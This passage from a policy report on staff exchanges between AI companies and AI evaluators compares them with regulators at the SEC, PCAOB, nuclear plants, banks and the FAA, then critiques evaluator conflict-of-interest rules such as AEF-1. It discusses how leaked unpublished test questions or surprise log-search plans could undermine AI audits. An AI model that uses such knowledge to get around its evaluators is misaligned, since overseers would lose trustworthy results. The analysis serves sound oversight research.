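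The SEC did not find that any of KPMG's audits had reached a wrong conclusion, so the case is not evidence that lending staff makes audits worse. It does show how seriously a regulator can take the appearance of independence. The rules may also loosen, as Sibayan (2025), in *SEC's Chief Accountant Discusses Audit Inspections, Conflict-of-Interest Rule Changes*, reported that the SEC was considering whether to change its rules on conflicts between auditors and clients.

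### Accounting Fellows at the SEC

The SEC itself brings in people from the firms it oversees. Its Professional Accounting Fellows programme began in 1972 and was still taking applications in 2026. Fellows serve for two years in the Office of the Chief Accountant, which advises the SEC on accounting and auditing. They have the same responsibilities as permanent staff and may help write rules, answer companies' questions or oversee the bodies that set accounting standards.

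Applicants to the SEC's *Professional Accounting Fellowship Program* (2022) write an essay of eight to ten pages on a current problem in accounting or auditing, then defend it in front of staff and other candidates during a day of interviews. The program's two main rules on conflicts are that fellows must end all employment with their old firm before they start and must recuse themselves from every matter related to it.

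The first rule means that a fellowship is not a secondment, because the fellow has no right to return, but some fellows do return. *Captured*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes the career of Wes Bricker. He left PwC for an SEC fellowship, went back to PwC, returned to the SEC, where he became chief accountant, and then rejoined PwC as a vice chair. Another fellow had been PwC's liaison with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors of US listed companies. At the SEC he helped to oversee the PCAOB, and then he too went back to PwC.

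Leaving the old job still helps, because a fellow's former firm can't cut their salary or recall them halfway through a project, as an AI company could with a secondee. But a fellow who expects the firm to rehire them has much the same reason to avoid offending it as one with a written promise of a job.

Recusal can't remove this problem, because much of what fellows do affects every large firm at once. A rule that made audits cheaper and less thorough would suit all of the Big Four, and a fellow from any of them could work on it. An AI company's engineer who helped a government institute write a testing standard would pose the same problem. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the University of Texas's McCombs School of Business, mentions a worrying example from the US Treasury. Officials who had come from Big Four firms helped draft tax regulations that benefited their former clients,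 then returned to their old firms with promotions and higher pay.

Byard (2020), who spent a year in the same office as an academic fellow, gives the best defence of the system in *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door*. Byard points out that the office only advises the commissioners, who make the decisions and also hear from economists and academics with no ties to accounting firms. Career regulators would have biases of their own, and retired partners may have left before auditors started to use large-scale data analysis. The point about retired partners is even stronger for AI, where a researcher who left a company two years ago may never have worked with its current methods.

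Byard also argues that US regulation produces better results than Europe's, which relies more on career officials. Foreign companies' share prices rise when they list in the United States, and Byard believes the SEC's expertise is part of the reason. This is weak evidence, since American and European markets differ in many other ways.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the fellows make the SEC's work better or worse, but the programme is well enough regarded that others recommend or copy it. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) suggests it as a model for exchanges with firmer guardrails. In March 2026 the PCAOB launched its own two-year fellowship for practising auditors (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Launches Audit Practitioner Fellowship Program*). The advertised salary in Washington ranges from about $165,000 to $258,000. A non-profit AI evaluator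 would find it much harder to pay enough to persuade an engineer to leave a leading AI company for two years.

### What happens when regulators review their old firm's clients?

The evidence is better for another group at the SEC, the staff accountants who check companies' financial reports. Matthew Kubic, Sara Toynbee and Rui Silva collected 14 years of employment records for more than 250 of them. Of those who conducted reviews, 76% had a connection to a Big Four firm. The researchers then studied reviews in which one of these accountants checked a company audited by their former firm.

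According to the McCombs School of Business, review teams that included such a person flagged errors 16% to 19% of the time, depending on team size, compared with 32% for teams without one. The connected reviewers also asked fewer questions and pushed companies less often to amend their reports. Toynbee suspects they did this unconsciously.

This is a large difference, but the SEC did not assign reviewers at random, so connected reviewers may have handled companies that differed in other ways. The connection was also fairly remote, since the reviewers had not worked for the company under review and most had probably never met anyone there. An engineer who left an AI company for an auditor and then assessed their old team would have much closer ties.

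The SEC seems to have informally kept new reviewers away from companies that their old firms audited. Reviewers had a 3% chance of being assigned such a company in their first year, but a 25% chance by their second. The bias was strongest over the first three to five years, so this safeguard ended too early.

The PCAOB also lifts its restriction on matters affecting a former employer after 12 months. POGO found that a PCAOB staff member who looked into a whistleblower's complaint against PwC in 2018 had spent ten years at PwC. He had left eight years earlier, so based on the SEC evidence, his old job may not have mattered much by then. But when the whistleblower found out, it shook his faith in the investigation, which suggests that an auditor can appear to lack independence long after any real bias has faded.

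### Secondees at the Takeover Panel

The UK's Takeover Panel, which has supervised company takeovers since 1968, uses true secondments. Its Executive, which does the day-to-day work, combines permanent staff with people on loan from law firms, accountancy firms, investment banks and similar businesses, often for about two years. The director general has often been an investment banker on secondment.

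Secondees who have recently worked on bids are useful to the Panel because they will recognise familiar tricks, and during a contested bid the Panel may have to decide within hours whether a bidder has broken the rules. Secondees also take an understanding of the rules back to their firms, which may prevent some breaches. An AI company could benefit in the same way if an engineer returned from an auditor knowing what records an audit requires.

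A secondee might favour their own firm or its clients. The Panel has enough staff from different backgrounds to give a case to someone whose employer isn't involved. A company that disagrees with a ruling by the Executive can also ask a separate Hearings Committee to review it, and then appeal to an independent board.

These appeals work partly because a takeover has at least two sides. If a secondee goes easy on the bidder, the target or a rival bidder loses, and its lawyers have a strong reason to complain. An AI audit has no opposing side, and the people it should protect will probably never hear that a secondee went easy on the company.

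No study seems to compare the secondees' decisions with those of permanent staff. The Panel's long history shows that a regulator staffed with industry secondees can keep enough trust to operate, but it provides little evidence about whether the secondees are biased.

### How PCAOB inspection plans reached KPMG

The PCAOB inspects only a sample of each firm's audits, and it keeps its selection secret until shortly before the inspection so that the firm can't tidy up the files. KPMG had been doing badly in these inspections, and it began to recruit people who knew how the PCAOB worked.

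The leak happened in stages:

1. Brian Sweet, who had inspected KPMG for the PCAOB, left in spring 2015. According to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, he spent his last day packing paper documents and an external hard drive of confidential records into his computer bag. KPMG made him a partner and paid him $525,000, more than double his old salary.
2. At KPMG, Sweet told colleagues which audits the board planned to inspect that year.
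3. In 2016 KPMG obtained the new list. It came from an employee still at the PCAOB, by way of another former inspector who had followed Sweet to KPMG. Staff at KPMG then went back over files for some of the listed audits before the inspectors could see them.
4. The same thing happened again in early 2017, but this time someone inside KPMG raised the alarm. The firm reported the leak to the PCAOB and the SEC, and dismissed six people who had either received advance warning or known about it and failed to report it properly.
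5. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty. It admitted the facts in the SEC's order, as The DI Wire reported in *SEC Fines Audit Firm KPMG $50 Million for "Astounding" Misconduct*.

Prosecutors also brought criminal charges against several of the people involved. BTW Media cautions against describing the verdicts from that time as present convictions.

PCAOB staff had a duty to keep inspection plans secret, but this safeguard failed because the board relied too much on their honesty. Sweet could copy the records and take them with him, and the list of planned inspections was still useful when he arrived at KPMG because the inspections hadn't happened yet.

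A cooling-off period of a year would have made Sweet's list worthless. It would have done less to prevent the leaks of the 2016 and 2017 lists, which came from someone who had not left. Former colleagues stay in touch, and an employee who hopes to follow a friend to a better-paid job has a motive to help. Tighter control over who could see the lists would have been a better defence against leaks like these.

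KPMG's internal training did not prevent misconduct either. In the same order, the SEC found that some of the firm's auditors had cheated on internal exams, including exams on training that the SEC had ordered after earlier misconduct. It said some had lowered the pass mark by altering instructions to the firm's server, and passed with less than 25% of their answers correct.

AI auditors have secrets like the PCAOB's, such as unpublished test questions or a plan to search particular logs without warning. A secondee who returns to the company can take this knowledge with them. Changing the questions and plans afterwards helps only if no friend at the auditor passes on the new ones.

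The case doesn't show that moves from regulators to auditors are usually harmful. George Mason University reports on research by Maex, an accounting scholar who sees potential benefits for audit quality when former regulators join accounting firms. A new partner who knows what inspectors look for can use that knowledge to improve every audit, which is what the inspectors want, or only the ones they are about to inspect.

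### Favours or displays of skill?

Economists have two main hypotheses about how the hope of a new job affects people who oversee an industry. The rent-seeking hypothesis is that they will do favours for possible employers. The human capital hypothesis is that they will be tougher, because tough work builds and demonstrates the expertise that employers want. Which is right depends largely on why employers hire them.

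deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both ideas on SEC lawyers. They identified 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. By July 2011, 31% of the lawyers had left to join private law firms, 11% had gone elsewhere and 58% were still at the SEC. The researchers then looked back at how aggressively each lawyer had pursued their cases. They used three measures: the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

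Lawyers who later joined law firms were no more lenient than the others. They were associated with larger damages in cases that had damages, and there was no significant difference in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or of a charge against the chief executive. The association with tougher enforcement was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm in roughly the top quarter of the researchers' scale of specialisation, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive, though the last result was only marginally significant.

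These lawyers may have been more talented, and talented lawyers both win more and get better job offers. The results held when the researchers controlled for experience and for attending a leading university, but those are rough measures of talent. The researchers also note that whether the lawyers were more able or tried harder may not matter much for the SEC, since the public got tougher enforcement either way.

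A more serious gap is that the study covers only cases the SEC decided to bring, so it would miss a lawyer who did a favour by dropping an investigation. The researchers checked for this indirectly by comparing cases with more and less media attention, on the theory that a lawyer can't quietly drop a famous case, and found no sign of it. The gap would matter a great deal for an AI auditor, because the easiest way for an evaluator to do a company a favour is to not look into something.

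There were also some signs of favours. On certain measures, lawyers who later joined specialist firms were less aggressive if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC lawyers. Such firms may value connections more than skill. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms were no tougher or softer than their colleagues.

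Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. According to deHaan and colleagues, an early version of the paper found that these analysts tended to be tough raters except in their last year before leaving. The published version, *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. It found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but found no sign that they inflated those of the other companies they rated.

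Menon and Williams (2004) found in *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as a director or senior executive had larger abnormal accruals than other companies. Accruals are items of income or cost that a company records before or after the cash changes hands, and unusually large ones can be a sign that managers are overstating profits. The auditors may have trusted their old colleague too much, or the former partner may have known what the auditors would miss.

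Later research on auditors who join clients is divided. deHaan and colleagues cite several studies that linked hiring a former auditor to either no change or an improvement in the quality of a company's accounts. The American Accounting Association describes another study in which the researchers saw a benefit in having an audit committee member who knew the audit firm from the inside.

SEC staff also seem to have influence after they leave. When the SEC questions something in a company's filing, it sends a comment letter, and the company may have to amend the filing. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending their filings than companies that used other lawyers. Lawyers who had left the SEC more recently accounted for the result, which suggests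 that knowing current SEC staff helped.

### Why do the results differ?

These studies are more consistent than they seem. An SEC lawyer who wins a large penalty from one company impresses law firms that defend many others, and it is those firms that hire, not the penalized company. A rating analyst who joins a company they rated was judging a future employer that benefits directly from a better rating. The comment-letter study measures how people use their connections after leaving the SEC, so a lawyer could be tough while there and still get clients a better deal afterwards.

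AI evaluators are more like the rating analysts, because the companies they assess are among the most likely to hire them. The small number of such companies strengthens the incentive to be lenient. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tough report lowers an evaluator's chance of an offer from the audited company from 10% to 5%, but raises the chance from each other possible employer from 4% to 5%. With twenty other employers, the evaluator gains 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 expected offers from them and loses 0.05 from the audited company, so an ambitious evaluator does better by being tough. With only three, the gain is 0.03 and the loss is still 0.05, so the same evaluator does better by being lenient.

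More encouragingly, most AI auditors, unlike the SEC, have no official power for a former employee to influence. Law firms may hire SEC lawyers for their influence over the agency, but an AI company that recruits an evaluator probably wants their technical skill, and finding a serious flaw is a good way to show it. This difference will shrink if governments start to rely on auditors' conclusions when deciding whether a company may release a model.

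Waiting for a former employee's loyalties to weaken would also sacrifice much more useful knowledge in AI than in accounting, because AI develops so quickly. Among the SEC's reviewers, bias towards a former firm's clients took three to five years to begin to fade. If AI companies still release major models about every 110 days, three years would span about ten releases. By then, almost everything a former engineer knew about the company's models would be out of date.

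Recusing people from one company's audits loses less of their expertise than making them wait before they work on any audits. An SEC fellow from one of the Big Four can still work on matters that involve the other three. An engineer from one of the four AI companies that METR assessed in early 2026 could also help audit the other three, if those companies would let in a competitor's former employee. But the SEC has many other accountants when one has to step aside, while a six-person AI audit team might lose the only member who has ever trained a large model.

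## What do inspectors stationed inside banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers show?

In three American industries, overseers have worked inside the firms they oversee for long enough to provide evidence of how this works in practice. Banks and nuclear plants host government inspectors who spend most of their working time on site. The arrangement goes further at aircraft makers, where some of the company's own engineers approve designs on the government's behalf.

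### Examiners inside large banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) keeps teams of examiners at several of the largest US banks, which it supervises. Examiners can read a bank's records and question its staff, and obstructing them is a crime. If they find a weakness, the Federal Reserve can lower the bank's rating, fine the bank or order it to fix the problem. Most of this stays secret, and a bank may not publish its examiners' criticisms, so outsiders can rarely judge how tough the examiners were.

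These powers did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. In late spring 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its work on risks to the whole financial system, as Beim (2014) told the Senate. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, the initially confidential review found that examiners working inside banks felt they needed to stay on friendly terms with the banks' staff, and often thought a "non-confrontational style" made their work easier. Beim found "excessive deference" to the banks and a reluctance to press them to change.

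The examiners' reasoning was partly right. Bankers explain more to examiners they like, and even an examiner with a legal right to every document needs help finding the important ones. But an examiner who depends on bankers' goodwill has a reason to avoid findings that would damage it. An embedded AI evaluator has the same reason, and has no legal powers to use if the company's goodwill is lost.

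Beim urged the New York Fed to hire independent-minded experts and let them speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks follow the rules, seemed to fit that description. According to ProPublica, the New York Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs and fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio at work between November 2011 and May 2012, according to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*.

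One set of recordings concerns a deal in which Goldman was paid to help the Spanish bank Santander appear better capitalised. This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* reports that the New York Fed's senior official at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady". The examiners questioned Goldman about it, but one of them later worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals. An AI evaluator might use much the same argument for softening a report to keep its access.

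Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to change this finding, she refused, and the New York Fed fired her soon afterwards. She sued, claiming retaliation. The New York Fed said in a statement quoted by PBS that it had fired her "entirely on performance grounds". A judge threw out the case in 2014 because the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so no court decided why she lost her job.

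The recordings are better evidence of how examiners talked than of why Segarra was fired. They cover one team at one bank, and she chose when to record. Still, they fit what Beim had found two years before she arrived, when he was working for the New York Fed and had no dispute with it. The pressure on Segarra came from her own employer, not Goldman. An AI evaluator's managers could put the same pressure on a colleague whose draft threatened their relationship with a company.

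The Federal Reserve's national board responded by announcing a review of whether examiners' views reached senior officials. At a Senate hearing in November 2014, Dudley said supervision was stronger than ever, but ProPublica reports that Democratic senators were unconvinced. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570* includes a complaint in the opening statement that the New York Fed seemed to have gone back to business as usual. Going by its headline, the Bloomberg article covers a later plan to reduce closeness between banks and examiners, which the government dropped during Donald Trump's first term.

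The usual remedy for deference is rotation, moving examiners to another bank before they get too comfortable. The lead examiner at a large bank typically moves after about five years. But examiners who leave can take with them knowledge that nobody wrote down. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that New York Fed examiners had noticed risks in the unit responsible years earlier but never carried out the examinations they had planned. The team had lost much of its knowledge of the unit because of a staff reorganisation in 2011.

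### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants as a trial in 1974. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC sped up the programme's expansion after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and had resident inspectors at every operating site by 1981. A site with one or two reactors now normally has two inspectors, and a site with three reactors has three.

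Federal regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have passed identity, security and radiation checks. The plant must supply an office of about 250 square feet, which the NRC furnishes. Plant staff are forbidden to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends or holidays, and try to avoid coming at predictable times.

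The NRC employs the resident inspectors and pays their salaries, but it charges the plant for inspection hours. This resembles financial auditing, where critics worry that the firm under review pays its reviewer, but a plant can't choose its inspector, negotiate the price or stop paying. If an inspector finds something serious, the NRC may send more inspectors, which raises the plant's bill.

Resident inspectors live near the plant, and often many of their neighbours work there. NRC rules allow inspectors to join sports events, religious activities and youth groups where they might have inconsequential contact with plant employees, and encourage their families to do a fair share of the driving. A family member's job at the plant is more serious. If an NRC office assistant's spouse works there, for example, managers may have to stop the assistant from typing inspection reports about the spouse's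 work.

The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards a plant. The second half is easy to forget, but an inspector who has fallen out with a plant's managers may exaggerate its faults. NRC managers use several checks:

- They watch each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable, and record a view of the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review.
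- They visit plants, tour them, and compare what they see with what the inspector has been reporting.
- They ask plant managers for feedback. Senior NRC managers have to check whether any complaints are valid, since a plant may simply dislike a tough inspector.
- They send each resident to inspect another site for at least one week a year.

Spending a week at another plant is an easy way to keep inspectors from treating one plant's habits as normal. An evaluator who has come to accept that an AI company reads only 5% of its agents' transcripts might question that figure again after a week at a company that reads 20%.

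### How long should an inspector stay?

The NRC limited resident inspectors to seven years at one site from 1997 until September 2025, when it raised the limit to ten. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, attributes the change to continued difficulty in filling the posts. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*, explains that residents have to live near the plants, so the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years.

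With a longer limit, the NRC has fewer posts to fill each year. If there are 140 posts and everyone serves the full term, it has to fill 140 / 7 = 20 a year under a seven-year limit and 14 under a ten-year limit. Each new resident also spends a smaller share of a longer tour learning how the plant works.

The NRC's staff argued that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity during longer tours. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) shows that one of those safeguards was already having trouble. The measure of residents' objectivity "through diverse experience" received the worst rating, red. The NRC blamed a government shutdown and expected the measure to recover in 2026. Seven resident offices had also fallen below 90% staffing, though this was better than in earlier years.

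The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons sites, also relaxed rotation. It had recommended tours of three to five years but did not strictly enforce this. According to the NRC, the board decided in 2022 that objectivity was not a concern when weighed against keeping the posts filled. Both bodies relaxed rotation because they were short of people. AI auditors have far fewer qualified people to choose from, so they would probably face the same pressure quickly.

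Official reviews have found more problems with appearances than with inspectors' conduct. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the NRC's guidance on tour lengths had been inconsistent since 2024, with one document setting a firm seven-year limit and another allowing exceptions. The inspector general said this could weaken public confidence and contribute to an appearance of conflict, but did not substantiate a related allegation. The finding does not show whether resident inspectors become more lenient over time.

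The same office investigated a complaint that an NRC supervisor had suppressed violations found by inspectors, and did not substantiate it either. The supervisor had sometimes disagreed with at least one inspector, but there was evidence that the supervisor had later accepted the inspector's view or acted on it. NRC staff also have formal ways to pursue disagreements with their managers. Segarra's case suggests that inspectors need such protection inside their own organisation as well as against the firm they inspect.

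Resident inspectors can still miss serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Warning signs had been visible for years, and NRC inspectors had known about some of them. NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the NRC let it run until February 2002. The agency had the legal power to order the shutdown but was reluctant to use it, and its inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision.

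The amount of inspection also depends on policy. In 2026 the NRC announced changes that it expected would cut its standard inspection hours by about 38%, while keeping resident inspectors at the plants. It said the industry's strong performance justified the changes.

### Aircraft makers' employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new aircraft design but does not have enough engineers to check each detail itself. Congress lets it delegate much of this work. Since 2009 Boeing has done delegated work under an Organization Designation Authorization, which works roughly like this:

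1. The FAA authorises the manufacturer to run a certification unit and approves the procedures it will follow.
2. The manufacturer selects engineers from its own staff to join the unit. Boeing called them authorised representatives.
3. For each project, the FAA decides which approvals to keep for itself and which to hand to the unit.
4. A representative checks that part of the design meets FAA rules and approves it on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing continues to pay their salary.

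Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers who reported to it directly, but the new system put company managers between the engineers and the FAA. By the time of the 737 MAX investigations, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

The practical case for delegation is strong because the engineers who know a design best do the detailed checks, and the regulator can concentrate on the riskiest parts. But they serve both their employer and the regulator, who can want different things when a project is late.

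Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. The panel also saw signs that Boeing's representatives had faced undue pressure, which it linked to their conflicting duties.

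The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published a longer investigation in September 2020. It described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Several authorised representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to this.

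The committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These answers don't show that anyone approved an unsafe part, but hindsight can't explain them, because Boeing carried out the survey two years before the first crash. The second figure may matter more, because an overseer can do little about pressure that nobody reports.

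Delegation was only one cause of the disaster. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development, and many FAA staff did not know. Both organisations relied on poor assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists on other safety questions, including how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris. Moving every approval back to the FAA would not have stopped its managers from siding with Boeing.

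Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- The FAA has to approve each new member of a manufacturer's certification unit and assign advisers to the members.
- Unit members can contact the FAA directly.
- Managers who threaten or harass unit members, or give them conflicting duties, can face fines.
- Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, and their employees have protection if they report violations.
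- The FAA can't delegate approval of certain critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them.

Congress had made it riskier for managers to pressure these engineers, but they still worked for Boeing. An expert panel set up by the Act reported in February 2024 that a reorganisation at Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but the company could still retaliate through decisions about an engineer's salary or place in the order for layoffs.

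### Where the comparisons hold for AI

The table compares the three arrangements with embedded AI evaluators.

| | Bank examiner | Nuclear resident | Aircraft maker's representative | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can demand records; the Federal Reserve can issue orders and fines | Legal right of access; the NRC can fine or shut the plant | Approves designs for the FAA | Only what the contract gives |
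| Source of pay | The Federal Reserve | The NRC, which bills the plant | The manufacturer | The auditor, often from donations |
| Rotation | About five years for lead examiners | Ten-year limit, and a week elsewhere each year | No fixed limit | Depends on the contract |
| After an unwelcome finding | The bank has to respond, usually in secret | The plant has to respond, usually in public | The manufacturer still controls pay and promotion | The auditor may publish, with redactions; the company may end its access |

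Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fits the daily work well, because bank examiners and AI evaluators both need help from the staff they oversee. If examiners became deferential despite having legal authority, there is good reason to expect the same of evaluators who lack it.

Bank examiners have more power than AI evaluators, because a bank can't end its examiners' access. But AI evaluators have the advantage that they can usually publish at least part of what they find. If the New York Fed had published its examiners' findings on Goldman, the Fed's managers would have found it harder to suppress Segarra's.

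In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) says the AI Evaluator Forum's model borrows from nuclear resident inspectors, but argues that its members lack the independence this comparison implies. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the people checking BP and Shell.

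The nuclear case suggests that who can withhold the money matters more than where it comes from, though its source is a fair question about appearances. Nuclear plants pay for their own inspection more directly than any AI company pays METR, but this gives them little influence over the inspectors because the law sets the charge and the NRC collects it. A donor with shares in an AI company has a less direct link to the evaluator but can decide not to renew a grant.

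The comparison between AI evaluators and resident nuclear inspectors is weaker on technical matters. A reactor may run for decades with much the same equipment, so an inspector who has been at a plant for eight years probably knows it better than almost any newcomer could. An evaluator's knowledge of a particular AI model soon goes out of date. Nuclear inspectors can also check a reactor against detailed licence conditions, which AI evaluators don't have.

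Most embedded AI evaluators currently have the opposite problem from long-serving residents, because their postings are short. If a member of Apollo Research's team needs three weeks to learn OpenAI's systems, nearly a fifth of a four-month posting is gone. Rotation could soon matter, however, for METR's work at Anthropic, which is open-ended. METR also works at OpenAI, so it could send people from one company to the other for a week, as the NRC does with its residents, if both companies trusted it to keep each one's secrets from the other.

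The aviation case is more relevant to the company staff who help embedded evaluators than to the evaluators themselves, who work for the auditor. An engineer who explains a monitor to METR is in a similar position to a Boeing representative who tells the FAA about a simulator test. Unlike the representative, though, the engineer has no formal duty to the overseer and no legally assigned adviser there. An engineer seconded to an auditor on company pay would be even more like the representative, because they would do the overseer's work while their employer set their salary.

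## Which rules would an exchange programme need?

AI evaluators already have conflict-of-interest rules, but they wrote them mainly for their own permanent staff. Some would suit secondees well, but others have gaps that would matter much more if companies lent staff to auditors.

### What evaluators require now

The AI Evaluator Forum published its AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, a list of the lab's policy work, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it. AEF-1 includes a checklist for each evaluation. Going by the clauses cited by Bak-Coleman and in Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, its main requirements on conflicts are:

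- The company whose system is under evaluation does not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it.
- The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any equity stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator.
- The evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

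The forum's open letter of September 2026 adds a condition about payment, that no reward should depend on the findings.

These clauses forbid control by the audited company, but evaluators mostly have only to disclose other conflicts, not avoid them. An auditor could apparently use a secondee from a rival company and still comply, as long as it answered yes to the question about employment.

Transluce goes further in its own policy and recuses anyone who works for an AI developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. An interest held by a spouse, partner or dependant counts too. However, the recusal doesn't extend to the developer's rivals, so an OpenAI engineer on loan to Transluce could help evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic's test of independence has the same gap, since it covers equity in the company under evaluation but not in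 its competitors.

Evaluators disagree about whose money they can take. METR refuses money from frontier AI companies and donations from their employees. Transluce accepts employees' donations but publishes what share of its revenue they provide. In 2025, Anthropic employees provided 32% and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unrestricted donations. Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates, and argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve a fair market price for their work. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and won't take grants or investments from those companies outside the contracts.

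METR's policy also contains a more general test, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if METR published all of this. This is a practical test of independence in appearance, and it can cover a close friendship or a brother's shares, which a checklist might leave out. But staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and people who have worked in a small field for years may guess badly.

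Brundage and colleagues propose rules on equity and cooling-off periods that are stricter than any of these policies. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At present an evaluator completes its own AEF-1 checklist, and nobody has the power to penalise a wrong answer.

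### Does AEF-1 have loopholes?

Bak-Coleman argued in December 2026 that evaluators can comply with AEF-1 while having serious conflicts of interest, and that AEF-1 ignores the large existing literature on the subject. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, compared with about one page for the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' policy.

The clearest gap concerns past work. AEF-1 asks whether staff "simultaneously" work for the company, so someone who resigned last week can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives two cases:

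- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI credits Hewitt as a contributor to the system card (the published safety report) for its GPT-4o model. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

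Neither case is evidence that anyone slanted a finding. AEF-1's general disclosure clause might also cover recent work of this kind, but the evaluator would have to decide whether the work is relevant. Asking directly about the past four years would remove that discretion with almost no extra effort.

AEF-1 also doesn't ask about job offers. According to Bak-Coleman, METR's November assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. It disclosed the talks anyway, in the section of its report that Bak-Coleman cites. It is less clear whether the evaluator should have stayed on the assessment. An accounting firm could remove someone in this position from the audit team, as IESBA's rules suggest, but METR's team was so small that removing one person could have delayed the work considerably.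 How much the talks matter also depends on what the evaluator did. Someone who collected data on computing had less chance to favour Anthropic than someone who helped to decide METR's headline estimate.

Bak-Coleman is also right that AEF-1 restricts control by the audited company but not by its competitors. The control clause alone would not stop OpenAI from controlling the finances of an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's example is OpenAI's assessor Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

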